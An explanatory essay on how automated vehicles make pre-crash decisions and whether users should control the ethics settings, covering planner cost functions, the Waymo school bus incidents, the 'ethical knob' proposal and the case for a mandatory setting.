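# User control and explicability in the crash decisions of automated vehicles

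## What an automated car decides before a crash and what its user controls

In an automated vehicle (AV), software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Sometimes somebody will probably get hurt whatever the AV does. The software then chooses how hard to brake and where to steer, and this choice shifts danger between the passenger, a pedestrian and whoever is in the next lane. A crash decision is this choice and the weights used to make it. The user is the person who rides in, owns or hires the AV, whether or not they know how to drive.

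Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about who should set the rule for crash decisions. Some would let the user set it, some would have society set it, and others want no rule or would leave the decision to chance. They also disagree about whether the people harmed by these decisions can demand a reason, or only a car with a good safety record. Both disputes depend on what the software computes and when a person can still change the result.

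### Cars that hand control back, and cars that do not

*J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation. The robotaxi company Waymo and US accident investigators both use this classification. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver does at least part of the driving and watches the road throughout, so these cars are not AVs. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within set limits, such as a motorway traffic jam, but a person must stay ready to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it prompts the person to take over, and it disengages immediately when the person requests control.

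A Level 4 system also handles its own failures by bringing the car to a stable stop, but it still works only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. At both levels, everyone aboard counts as a passenger, including anyone in the driver's seat.

Level 3 systems have always been rare and are now rarer. Mercedes-Benz introduced the first US-approved one in 2023, for speeds up to about 40 mph, but the newest S-Class reached the US without it, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. BMW sold a Level 3 system for slow traffic on German motorways only from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Both firms are still developing successors. For now, the typical AV is a company-owned Level 4 robotaxi that a passenger summons by phone. Because the passenger neither owns the car nor sits at its controls,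 "user control" refers to much less than it does in a private car.

### Goodall's argument

The debate over crash decisions largely began with Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, who knew of no published work on how highly automated cars ought to crash. Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that some decisions before a crash are moral.

The argument starts from the claim that even a faultless AV will crash. In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible movement ends in a collision. A car waiting at a red light is in this state when other cars surround it and a distracted lorry driver is coming up behind. A human driver would improvise, whereas an AV follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, with time to think. When every option risks injury, ranking the options means ranking injuries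 to different people. Goodall concluded that the person who writes the ranking makes a moral decision.

Goodall's illustration is a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the AV's lane. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus driver corrects in time and otherwise produces a worse crash than the head-on one. Better sensors would sharpen the odds, but they would not show how much gambling with the bus passengers' safety is acceptable. Goodall offered a primitive formula for comparing the paths:

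$$f(X)=\sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is one path the car could take, $x$ is one possible outcome of it, $P$ is the probability of that outcome and $s$ is its severity. The sum is the path's expected harm, which is each harm's probability multiplied by its severity, added up over the people exposed. Engineers have most difficulty estimating the probabilities, but the hard moral question is how to measure severity. If the software measured it by insurance cost, for instance, it would steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, penalising the rider who had taken care.

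In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall argued that ethics comes in whenever a driver moves risk from one person to another, as when a car crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. This answers the obvious objection that dilemmas like the bus on the bridge almost never happen. Ordinary driving becomes the main case instead, which strengthens the claim because the software makes the same kind of calculation on a quiet street as it does before a crash.

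### How the software picks a path

The part of the software that matters here is the planner, which compares possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a research planner with its code, so its workings are open to view. It runs through a short cycle:

1. A neural network predicts where each nearby road user is likely to go, as a spread of positions around the likeliest track. The planner generates many candidate paths for the car and works out, for each path, the chance of hitting each road user.
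2. It estimates the harm of each possible collision on a scale from 0 to 1, from the masses and speeds of the parties, the angle and the area of impact. Probability times harm gives the risk to each person. Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk drop into a reserve class, for use only when nothing better exists.
3. It gives every remaining path a cost, which adds up risk, discomfort and lost travel time. If only reserve paths remain, it counts risk alone.
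4. It picks the cheapest path, follows it for one time step, and starts again.

The harm estimate deliberately leaves out age and gender, but it treats people inside vehicles differently from pedestrians and cyclists, using coefficients from US crash records.

Most of the ethics sits in the risk part of the cost, which Geisslinger and colleagues built from four terms:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

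$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone in the scene. $J_E$ grows as the risks become more unequal, and $J_M$ depends only on the worst harm that could occur, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives less weight, though never zero, to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The $w$ values set how much each term counts. An ethics setting is a set of such weights, or any other rule for trading one person's risk against another's.

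Geisslinger and colleagues did not say what the weights should be. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, they compared a planner that used equal weights and no responsibility term with one that minimised only its own car's risk. With equal weights, the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the car's own risk rose. The advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear in the crashes that occurred in the simulation. The simulated traffic also never reacted to the car. Still, the test shows that changing the weights moves risk between groups of people.

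A planner also needs a rule about whose view of the danger counts. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a collision can be minor for the car and grave for a cyclist, and that a driver with the AV in a blind spot faces more uncertainty than the AV does. They ran a planner in 683 simulated scenes with three objectives, which were to minimise the AV's own risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two. At one T-junction, the planner turned left ahead of an approaching car when minimising only the AV's risk, but waited under the other two objectives. Compared with minimising only the AV's risk, using the average cut the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent and raised the AV's own by 7 to 9 per cent. Minimising only everyone else's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put so much of it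 on the AV. Tolksdorf and colleagues noted that, for now, balancing safety, travel time and ethics falls mainly to the designer.

Commercial systems may work differently, and learned driving models can produce a path without writing out a sum like this at all.

### Brake or swerve: an invented example

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of an AV with one passenger. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 40 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, at severity 0.2, with no harm to the passenger. If it swerves, the chance of hitting the pedestrian falls to 5 per cent, at the same severity, but the car has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a parked lorry, at severity 0.6 for the passenger. These figures are invented, and the example ignores comfort and travel time.

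| Path | Expected harm to pedestrian | Expected harm to passenger | Total, equal weights | Total, passenger counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Swerve | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The car swerves if it weights the passenger and the pedestrian equally. If it gives the passenger double weight, it stays in its lane, and the pedestrian's expected harm is eight times what it would be if the car swerved.

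A slight preference for the customer, far short of double weight, is enough to flip the decision, because the two totals are equal when the passenger counts about 1.17 times as much as the pedestrian. Braking would also win with equal weights if the software estimated the chance of hitting the pedestrian under braking at 34 per cent instead of 40. A planner that compared only the worst possible harms would brake too, since 0.2 is less than 0.6. An onlooker who saw the car brake and hit the pedestrian could not tell which explanation was true.

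### What the user can control, and when

Users can first exert control before the trip, when they choose a vehicle or taxi service or decide not to ride. This gives them only limited control, because a buyer who does not know the weights used in a vehicle's crash decisions cannot choose a vehicle based on them.

Settings such as a destination or a preferred speed affect how much risk a trip involves, but not whose risk counts for more. Some writers have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let users control the weights given to different people's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues called user choice an important requirement, but they also wanted the weights to come from a consensus of all road users.

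Once the car is moving, the user's control depends on the level of automation. A reviewer in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* grabbed the wheel when a test car tried to change lanes into the path of a faster one. That worked because the car was at Level 2 and the reviewer was watching the road. A Level 3 user can also take over at once, but may well have been reading instead of watching the road. A Level 4 passenger can ask the system to stop the car or to disengage, but the SAE International standard allows the system to delay disengaging. To reduce the risk of a crash, the designer may also rule out human takeover entirely.

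After the event, the user and other people can complain or bring a claim. According to Education Week (2026), school districts in Austin and Atlanta told the police that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, and the police issued citations to the company. A complaint may change the next version of the software, but it comes too late to protect the person who was in the road.

None of this lets a user intervene in the last second before a crash. A passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop, according to Goodall's chapter, while US highway designers allow a driver 7 to 14 seconds to understand and respond to an unusual situation at that speed. The design figures allow for complicated manoeuvres, such as approaching a toll gate, and an alert driver can brake far sooner, but nobody in an AV has to be alert. In examples from Tolksdorf and colleagues, the planner looked two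 seconds ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. Someone looking up from a phone would have to see the danger, understand it and find the right control within that distance. Even then, a robotaxi passenger could only ask for a stop, and the software would choose how to carry it out. To influence the last second at all, users would have to choose a setting beforehand.

### The Austin school bus

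If anyone has control during a trip, it may be a person the rider never meets. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and no crash occurred. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it released them in March 2026.

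In the SAE standard, remote assistance means giving information or advice while the software continues driving. The agent in Michigan therefore could not steer the car, but had the only influence that mattered. A rider in the back seat could probably have seen the flashing lights, but the system would still have sent its question to the agent. The Austin school district had also tried to exert control before or around the time of the event. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

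The incident did not involve a crash decision, because the car was standing still and there was time to consult remote staff. Remote staff are unlikely to help when there is no time to consult them. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica the same month, the agent the NTSB mentions called 911 after the impact.

An earlier fault in the same cars came from the planner's own trade-offs. Waymo described it in a December 2025 recall filing to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covering 3,067 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software included a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register itself as blocking the bus and drive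 past the flashing lights to get out of the way. The new prediction method and the existing feature together ranked a bus's progress above children's safety, which nobody had intended and no rider had any part in.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's response that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

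### Explicability and the two meanings of "arbitrary"

Explicability requires that people can understand a decision and hold someone to account for it. The Austin incident comes fairly close to meeting the first requirement, because investigators could identify the question, the answer and the town the answer came from. A reason is harder to identify when it lies in a numerical weight, as the brake-or-swerve example suggests. Goodall warned in 2014 that a neural network cannot provide an understandable explanation of how it reached a decision. A manufacturer that wanted to please its customers could therefore hide a bias towards its own passengers in one, and only long-run crash statistics would reveal it.

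People who object to unexplained crash decisions often call them arbitrary. The word has two meanings, and a decision can fit one without fitting the other. A decision can be arbitrary because it was made for no relevant reason. If two paths scored the same and the car took whichever one the software had listed first, nothing relevant would explain why one person was hurt rather than another. A decision can also be arbitrary because the people it harms never learn the reason. A manufacturer that secretly counted its passengers double would have a sensible commercial reason, but the pedestrian in the example would know only that the car did not swerve.

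Disclosing the basis for a crash decision removes the secrecy, but it doesn't supply a reason where none existed or make an existing reason a good one. If a manufacturer announced that its cars count passengers double, a pedestrian could no longer call the decision arbitrary for being secret or for lacking a reason, but could still call it wrong.

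## The case for letting the user choose the crash setting

For now, the company that builds the car usually picks the weights in its planner. The philosopher Jason Millar argued in 2014 and 2015 that the passenger should choose instead when the passenger's own life is at stake. A setting that the user chooses is called a personal ethics setting (PES). The main alternative is a mandatory ethics setting (MES), which would be the same in every AV.

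### Technology as a moral proxy

Millar's argument begins with the implanted defibrillator, which monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Some patients decide they no longer want resuscitation, but a defibrillator left on will resuscitate them anyway. The on-off setting therefore carries out a moral decision, whoever made it. Millar called such a device a moral proxy, by analogy with the relatives who make medical decisions for patients who cannot. An ideal human proxy only passes on what the patient would have wanted. If the patient can't change the setting, the device instead carries out the wishes of the doctors or engineers who can. In medicine this is paternalism, and the profession largely gave it up in the late twentieth century.

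For cars, Millar used the case of a passenger on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car cannot stop in time, so it can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. If the manufacturer has programmed it to carry straight on, and the passenger believes that an adult ought to take the risk, the car would kill a child on behalf of someone who would have refused. Millar thought the manufacturer's choice paternalistic even if it matched the passenger's wishes, because nobody had asked the passenger.

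A popular version of the argument, Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child*, compares the choice to a cancer patient's decision about chemotherapy. On this view, the tunnel case has no right answer, so a single answer for everybody "can only be offered arbitrarily", meaning without a relevant reason.

The medical comparison fits some passengers much better than others. A passenger who would rather hit the wall than the child risks only their own life, like a patient who refuses chemotherapy, and it is hard to see why a manufacturer should overrule that choice. But a passenger who would rather hit the child is deciding about somebody else's life, which no doctor would let a patient do. Millar gave the choice to the passenger because the passenger's life is in danger and the manufacturer's is not. That is a good reason not to let the manufacturer decide, but it is not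 enough to show that the passenger should decide alone, because the child's life is in danger too.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a knob that lets the passenger choose the crash setting, and asked how the law would treat it. The knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, other people's lives outweigh the passenger's. In impartial mode all lives count the same, and in egoistic mode the passenger's life comes first. The passenger could change the position from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car followed the chosen setting.

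They tried the knob on three situations in which somebody is certain to die:

| Situation | Egoistic | Impartial | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| Stay on course and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill the passenger | Stays on course | Follows a default or picks at random | Swerves |
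| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill the passenger | Stays on course | Swerves | Swerves |

The knob makes no difference in the top row because the passenger is in no danger there, so the car minimises deaths whatever the setting. Someone other than the user has to make that rule and the rule for breaking ties in impartial mode.

Contissa and colleagues thought that if the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use AVs and lose whatever safety the cars offer. If each manufacturer chose instead, they thought, competition for customers would push them all towards protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians. A knob would let people ride in a car that follows their own convictions. But it might not remove the danger to pedestrians, since customers who would have bought a protective car can turn the knob to egoistic.

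### Settings between the extremes

Before a real crash, nobody knows for certain who will die. A second version of the knob therefore turns continuously. Its position $x$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and a third party's life gets the weight $1-x$. In the simplest case, swerving endangers only the passenger and proceeding endangers only one other person. The car then compares two scores:

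$$D_{\text{swerve}} = x \cdot p_{\text{passenger}} \qquad D_{\text{proceed}} = (1-x) \cdot p_{\text{third party}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the person dies. The scores are expected harms, with death as the only harm and the user's weights built in, and the car does whatever has the lower score. Contissa and colleagues worked through a passenger who sets $x$ at 0.6, and so values their own life at one and a half times a stranger's:

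| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Third party's risk if it proceeds | Score for swerving | Score for proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Proceeds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |

With the setting at $x$, the car swerves only if the third party's risk is more than $x/(1-x)$ times the passenger's. At a setting of 0.6, that ratio is 1.5, so if swerving carries a 0.5 risk for the passenger, the car swerves only when the third party's risk exceeds 0.75. An impartial car would swerve when it exceeds 0.5. The passenger's mild selfishness therefore changes the outcome only when the third party's risk is between 0.5 and 0.75.

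When more people are involved, the car multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. With four passengers in the car and two people in the road, the 0.30 and 0.36 in the top row become 1.20 for swerving and 0.72 for proceeding. The car therefore drives on, even though the knob setting has not changed.

The knob also cannot express some moral disagreements. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. A car that adds up the risks stays on course, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. A car that follows a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls protects whoever would be worst off, so it swerves to reduce the highest individual risk from 0.9 to 0.6. Contissa and colleagues favoured adding up. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 0.45 chance of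 dying if the car swerved and a 0.225 chance if it did not. A user might still prefer the Rawlsian rule, but no position of the knob selects it.

Building something like the knob looks feasible. Tolksdorf and colleagues have already built a planner with rough equivalents of the egoistic, altruistic and impartial modes, although the designer rather than the user switches between them.

### Why a driver can plead necessity and a programmer may not

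The most original argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a state-of-necessity defence, which protects someone who harms another person to escape a grave danger they could not otherwise avoid. The details vary, but Contissa and colleagues found two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not bring about themselves, and their response must be proportionate to it. Their later lecture slides, also titled *The Ethical Knob*, illustrate the defence with two climbers hanging over a precipice on one fraying rope. If the upper climber does nothing, both will die. Cutting the rope kills the lower climber slightly sooner but saves the upper one.

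A human driver who stays on course and hits a pedestrian can plead necessity if the only alternative was a swerve that would have killed the driver. Contissa and colleagues thought this held even if the driver killed several people. A driver who is in no danger, but must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into one passer-by, may also be justified in staying on course, because the law condemns deliberately causing a death more than letting one happen.

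A programmer cannot easily argue that they merely let harm happen, or plead necessity. Deciding in advance that a car will keep straight on is as deliberate as deciding that it will swerve. The programmer is also not in danger, so they would have to plead necessity on behalf of somebody else, and whether one may do that is controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Santoni de Sio's view that the law does not generally allow killing an innocent person to save others.

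In a country that takes that view, programming the car either way would be legally doubtful when the choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger. The programmer would be choosing arbitrarily, because the two lives are equal and the programmer has no stake in either. Contissa and colleagues doubted that any jurisdiction would accept a car programmed to kill several pedestrians rather than its one passenger, although a driver who did the same might escape punishment.

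The knob returns the crash decision to a person whose own life is at risk. A passenger who chose the egoistic mode acted from self-preservation, a motive that the law already accepts in drivers. If a defence on this ground succeeded, the passenger would avoid criminal punishment but might still have to pay damages. Self-preservation is the only part of a driver's position that the knob restores, because the passenger chose in advance and so cannot claim merely to have let something happen.

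The timing of the choice is a problem, because a passenger who turns a knob at home is not in present danger the way a driver heading for a wall is. Contissa and colleagues answered that the passenger had the danger in mind when choosing, but that may not help much, because planning a harm usually makes it look worse. A court could well decide that someone who ranked pedestrians' lives below their own months earlier was not escaping from danger.

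The 2017 article makes weaker claims than an earlier statement of the proposal, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, which held that only the user should decide. The earlier paper also treated the necessity defence as certain to apply, whereas the 2017 article says it "may apply".

Even if the defence works, it mainly helps the person in the car. If the pedestrian's family complained that nobody had a reason for what the car did, they would have an answer only if somebody told them how the passenger had set the knob.

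### Who answers for the outcome

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, defended user choice on different grounds. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which something morally significant happens that people could have controlled, yet nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

Their example is a town where thunderstorms are so rare, and lightning rods so expensive, that officials decide not to require them. Lightning then strikes a building and kills people whom a rod would have saved. The builder broke no rule, the officials decided sensibly on the evidence, and no rod malfunctioned. AVs could produce gaps of this kind if society let manufacturers sell them without considering how they would distribute harm. Victims would be in much the same position as people hurt in a natural disaster.

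An ethics setting narrows the gap because it gives people control, and responsibility comes with control. The manufacturer becomes responsible for providing the setting and the user for choosing it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues compared this with bicycle helmets. Once helmets existed, manufacturers had to make them safe and riders had to wear them. They warned that without a setting, the car follows learned algorithms whose decisions are hard to predict and can look random from outside.

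This is a good argument for having a setting, but not for having the user, rather than someone else, choose it. If a legislature fixed one rule for all cars, people would know whom to blame for it, probably more easily than if they had to find out how a particular passenger had set a particular car.

The passenger's choice of weight also does not determine the outcome by itself. In the examples at $x=0.6$, the passenger's setting stayed the same, but the car went from swerving to proceeding because the software's estimate of the other person's risk fell from 0.9 to 0.7. If that estimate was wrong, an error the passenger could not control determined the outcome.

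For Soltanzadeh and colleagues, autonomy is the reason to give the choice to the user in particular. They treat crashes as failures of a whole road network and ask which values the network should preserve when it fails. One of these is people's authority over decisions that affect their own lives, which a network preserves, even in a crash, by letting users choose the setting. But their road network also counts pedestrians as users, and pedestrians cannot choose the setting, although their lives depend on it as much as the passenger's does.

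### How selfish may a setting be?

Contissa and colleagues tested their proposal with a hypothetical passenger who sets $x$ at 0.95. A pedestrian will certainly die if the car proceeds, and swerving carries a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger. The score for swerving is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the score for proceeding is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the car proceeds and kills the pedestrian, even though swerving had a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody.

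At this setting the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as the pedestrian's. The car would swerve for anyone who valued their own life at less than ten times a stranger's, so only a fairly extreme setting produces this result. But a knob without limits allows a worse outcome at 99 to 1, where the car kills the pedestrian to spare the passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubted that the outcome at 19 to 1 would be legal, and asked whether necessity could still excuse the one at 99 to 1 when the danger to the passenger was so remote.

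The philosopher Patrick Lin raised similar objections before the knob was proposed. *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) begins with the manufacturer's predicament. If a car swerves to save five people and kills one person in its new path, the company that programmed the swerve has killed that person. If the car does not swerve, people can blame the company for failing to prevent five deaths. An adjustable setting looks like a way out, because the company can say that the customer decided. The idea also seemed popular with customers, since 44 per cent of respondents in a survey that Lin cited wanted a personal setting and only 12 per cent wanted the manufacturer to decide.

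Lin argues that letting users choose the setting does not free the manufacturer from liability, because a company that sells a dial with a dreadful setting has still designed that setting and offered it to the public. Lin also objects that the dial invites people to make choices that nobody should make. The Conversation's *Self driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners*, a reply in favour of owners' choice, conceded that people could still fault a manufacturer for offering the choice. It also warned that if the manufacturer did escape liability, the user would carry all of it, even if they had never thought seriously about life-and-death decisions.

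Defenders of user choice mainly respond by proposing limits on the settings. Contissa and colleagues agreed with Lin that a manufacturer is liable if its settings permit an illegal choice, and they wanted regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would ban settings that let users discriminate by race or gender. They compared such a ban to compulsory seat belts, which also restrict freedom slightly to prevent serious harm.

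A legal limit rules out the worst settings and gives the manufacturer a clear boundary. It also leaves users less to decide. If the law capped $x$ at 0.6, for example, users could value themselves at up to one and a half times a stranger, and the legislature would have settled most of the moral question for them.

A regulator might have a practical reason to let cars favour their passengers to some degree, because people may otherwise be unwilling to use them. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an economics working paper, models the trade-off between minimising harm in unavoidable crashes and making cars that people will use. In the model, the best achievable level of passenger protection depends on how much safer AVs are than human drivers, how much drivers care about others, and how reluctant they are to switch. This supports giving passengers some priority, but it doesn't establish that each passenger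 should choose how much, since a regulator could set the same level for every car.

The other answer is to make selfish settings more expensive for users. An egoistic setting raises the risk to third parties, so Contissa and colleagues expected insurers to charge more for it or cover less. In later slides, they reported a preliminary simulation of this idea. A thousand cars, each starting at a random position on the knob, went through 1,000 rounds of crashes that set one passenger's safety against one pedestrian's. The cars adjusted their settings with experience. When the cost of a choice was low, such as a small premium or fine, settings across the population quickly became egoistic. They became altruistic only when the cost was quite high.

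Insurance premiums may do little to deter users from choosing selfish settings. An insurer prices a setting by the extra claims it expects, so if the setting rarely decides who gets hurt, the fair price will probably be low. A government could add a heavy surcharge, but then only wealthier passengers could afford priority over pedestrians. Low prices for selfish settings also expose the proposal to the prisoner's dilemma objection, that settings which each user finds sensible may leave everyone less safe.

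### From the user's knob to the car's

One later version of the knob gives the passenger less control. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that learns where to set the knob, to try to balance its passengers' preferences with social values. A genetic algorithm generates many neural networks, keeps those that do best in simulated collisions, and varies them to produce the next generation.

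Student notes from a lecture on this version, cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, give a rough idea of how it works. The passenger's moral attitude is one of several inputs, along with the number of pedestrians and how badly each person might be hurt. A car gets a reward for swerving where the average car would have gone straight, and a penalty for going straight where the average car would have swerved. If the notes are right, these incentives discourage the selfishness that the original knob permitted.

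Two of the knob's inventors, Lagioia and Sartor, worked on this version, which can be read as a retreat. It gives up much of what Millar wanted, because a proxy that weighs its user's wishes against everybody else's interests no longer simply carries out those wishes. In their lecture slides, Contissa and colleagues ask whether an AV is the user's alter ego, entitled to whatever biases the law allows its user, or an impartial mediator between different people. Millar assumes it is an alter ego, which is a natural way to think of a device inside a patient's chest but much less natural for a two-tonne vehicle on a public road.

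### A rider who owns nothing

Early defenders of user choice mostly had car owners in mind. The typical AV user today is a robotaxi passenger, who may spend ten minutes in the vehicle and never use it again. These passengers can usually express preferences only about the ride. A teaching case in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a hypothetical passenger who is late for a train, selects "fastest route" and repeatedly asks the car to go faster after it slows near a school. The passenger misses the train by three minutes and complains that the option was misleading. The option had changed the route but not the safety margins or the speed limits that followed from them.

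The case is invented, but the design seems right. A rider in a hurry is badly placed to decide how close a car should pass to children. The operator also has an interest in speed. WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) pointed out that quicker journeys let a robotaxi company make more trips and more profit, but possibly with more danger. If the company let riders trade safety for speed, riders in a hurry would often choose what suits the company, and people outside the car would bear part of the risk.

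A robotaxi could instead try to infer what its passenger wants. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) presents a system that infers passengers' driving preferences from what they say and do in the cabin, and warns that a wrong inference could have serious consequences in a dangerous situation. People also mean different things by the same broad preference, so a car trained on such data may suit some passengers better than others. Inferring from someone's tone of voice how much they value a stranger's life would be far harder than inferring their preferred driving style, and it would not give them a choice.

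Millar's own standard, drawn from consent in medicine, adds to the difficulty. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and the patient must have a reasonable set of options and be able to change their mind. Millar was wary of unexplained default settings, because a user who leaves one unchanged has not really consented to it. Asking a taxi passenger to rank human lives on a screen before the doors unlock would hardly meet this standard. Dirk Riehle has suggested on a personal website that people could store their moral values on a device, perhaps their phone, and transfer them to the taxi at the start of the ride. Passengers could then think through their choice once, at home, and revise it later. Riehle was not sure that this could be done, and added that society might disagree.

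The legal argument for the knob still applies when the passenger has no setting. If Contissa and colleagues are right, a robotaxi company that fixes the weights may be unable to plead necessity because, like a programmer, it chooses between lives in advance and is not in danger itself. They noted that customers could choose a setting indirectly by buying one of several cars with different fixed settings. Robotaxi passengers could choose between companies in the same way if the companies published their weights, but not in a town with only one service.

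When a robotaxi drives empty, as the Waymo car in Austin did, there is no passenger's life to weigh. Any rule about who should bear the risk on those trips has to come from the company or the law.

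## The case for one setting that applies to every car

In the best-known case for a mandatory ethics setting (MES), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that even if every user chose sensibly, they could all be in more danger than if the state had chosen for them. They concluded that the law should require every AV to minimise harm, even though a car would then sometimes sacrifice its own passenger to save a larger number of people.

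### Why each user chooses self-protection

Gogoll and Müller treated the choice of a setting as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by looking after themselves, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did so. The invented figures below show how this could happen to two AV users, Johanna and Karl, who share roads. Each figure is the number of deaths per year per 100,000 users in that person's position.

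| | Karl's car minimises total harm | Karl's car protects Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises total harm | Johanna 4, Karl 4 | Johanna 7, Karl 3 |
| Johanna's car protects Johanna | Johanna 3, Karl 7 | Johanna 6, Karl 6 |

If Karl's car minimises total harm, Johanna can lower her risk from 4 to 3 deaths per 100,000 by switching to self-protection. If Karl's car protects Karl, the same switch lowers her risk from 7 to 6. She gains whichever setting Karl uses. Karl can reason the same way, and they both end up with a risk of 6, when they would have had 4 if both cars minimised total harm. Each switch lowers the risk of the person who makes it by 1 and raises the other person's by 3.

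A promise would not help much, because each of them would gain by breaking it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce a bargain by retaliating against cheats, but Johanna seldom meets the same car twice and cannot see how its owner has set it. Gogoll and Müller also doubted that manufacturers could agree on a standard, since they are spread across the world and their customers would want something else. The remaining option is for the state to ban self-protective settings, which would remove every outcome in the table except 4 and 4. Johanna has a selfish reason to vote for the ban, although she would choose self-protection if the law let her.

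*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the paper, outlines the small model behind the claim. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose two are in one car and one is in the other, and everyone in one of the cars must die. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own passengers, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides, one or two people die, an average of 1.5. Protecting passengers therefore raises each person's chance of dying from one in three to one in two.

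A common setting saves lives only when one side has more people in danger or would suffer much greater harm. With one person in each car and equal risks, somebody would die under either setting, and the setting would only decide who. Gogoll and Müller wondered whether people would start sharing cars to be on the side with more people.

### How often the setting would matter

In the invented table, universal self-protection causes 50% more deaths than the common rule. A gap that large is plausible only if cars often have to trade one person's safety against another's. If the setting mattered a thousand times less, both users would face 4 deaths per 100,000 under the common rule and 4.002 if both protected themselves, while a lone self-protector would face 3.999 and the other person 4.003. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the common rule would save only two lives a year among 100 million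 users. If the law deterred even a few people from using AVs that are safer than human drivers, it could easily cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

Some philosophers doubt that a car will ever face an unavoidable crash and still have a meaningful choice about what to do. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) discusses Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car that cannot avoid a crash may have no meaningful choice left, while a car with enough control to choose may have enough to avoid the crash. Himmelreich put this forward cautiously, and Brändle and Schmidt think only engineering research can settle it.

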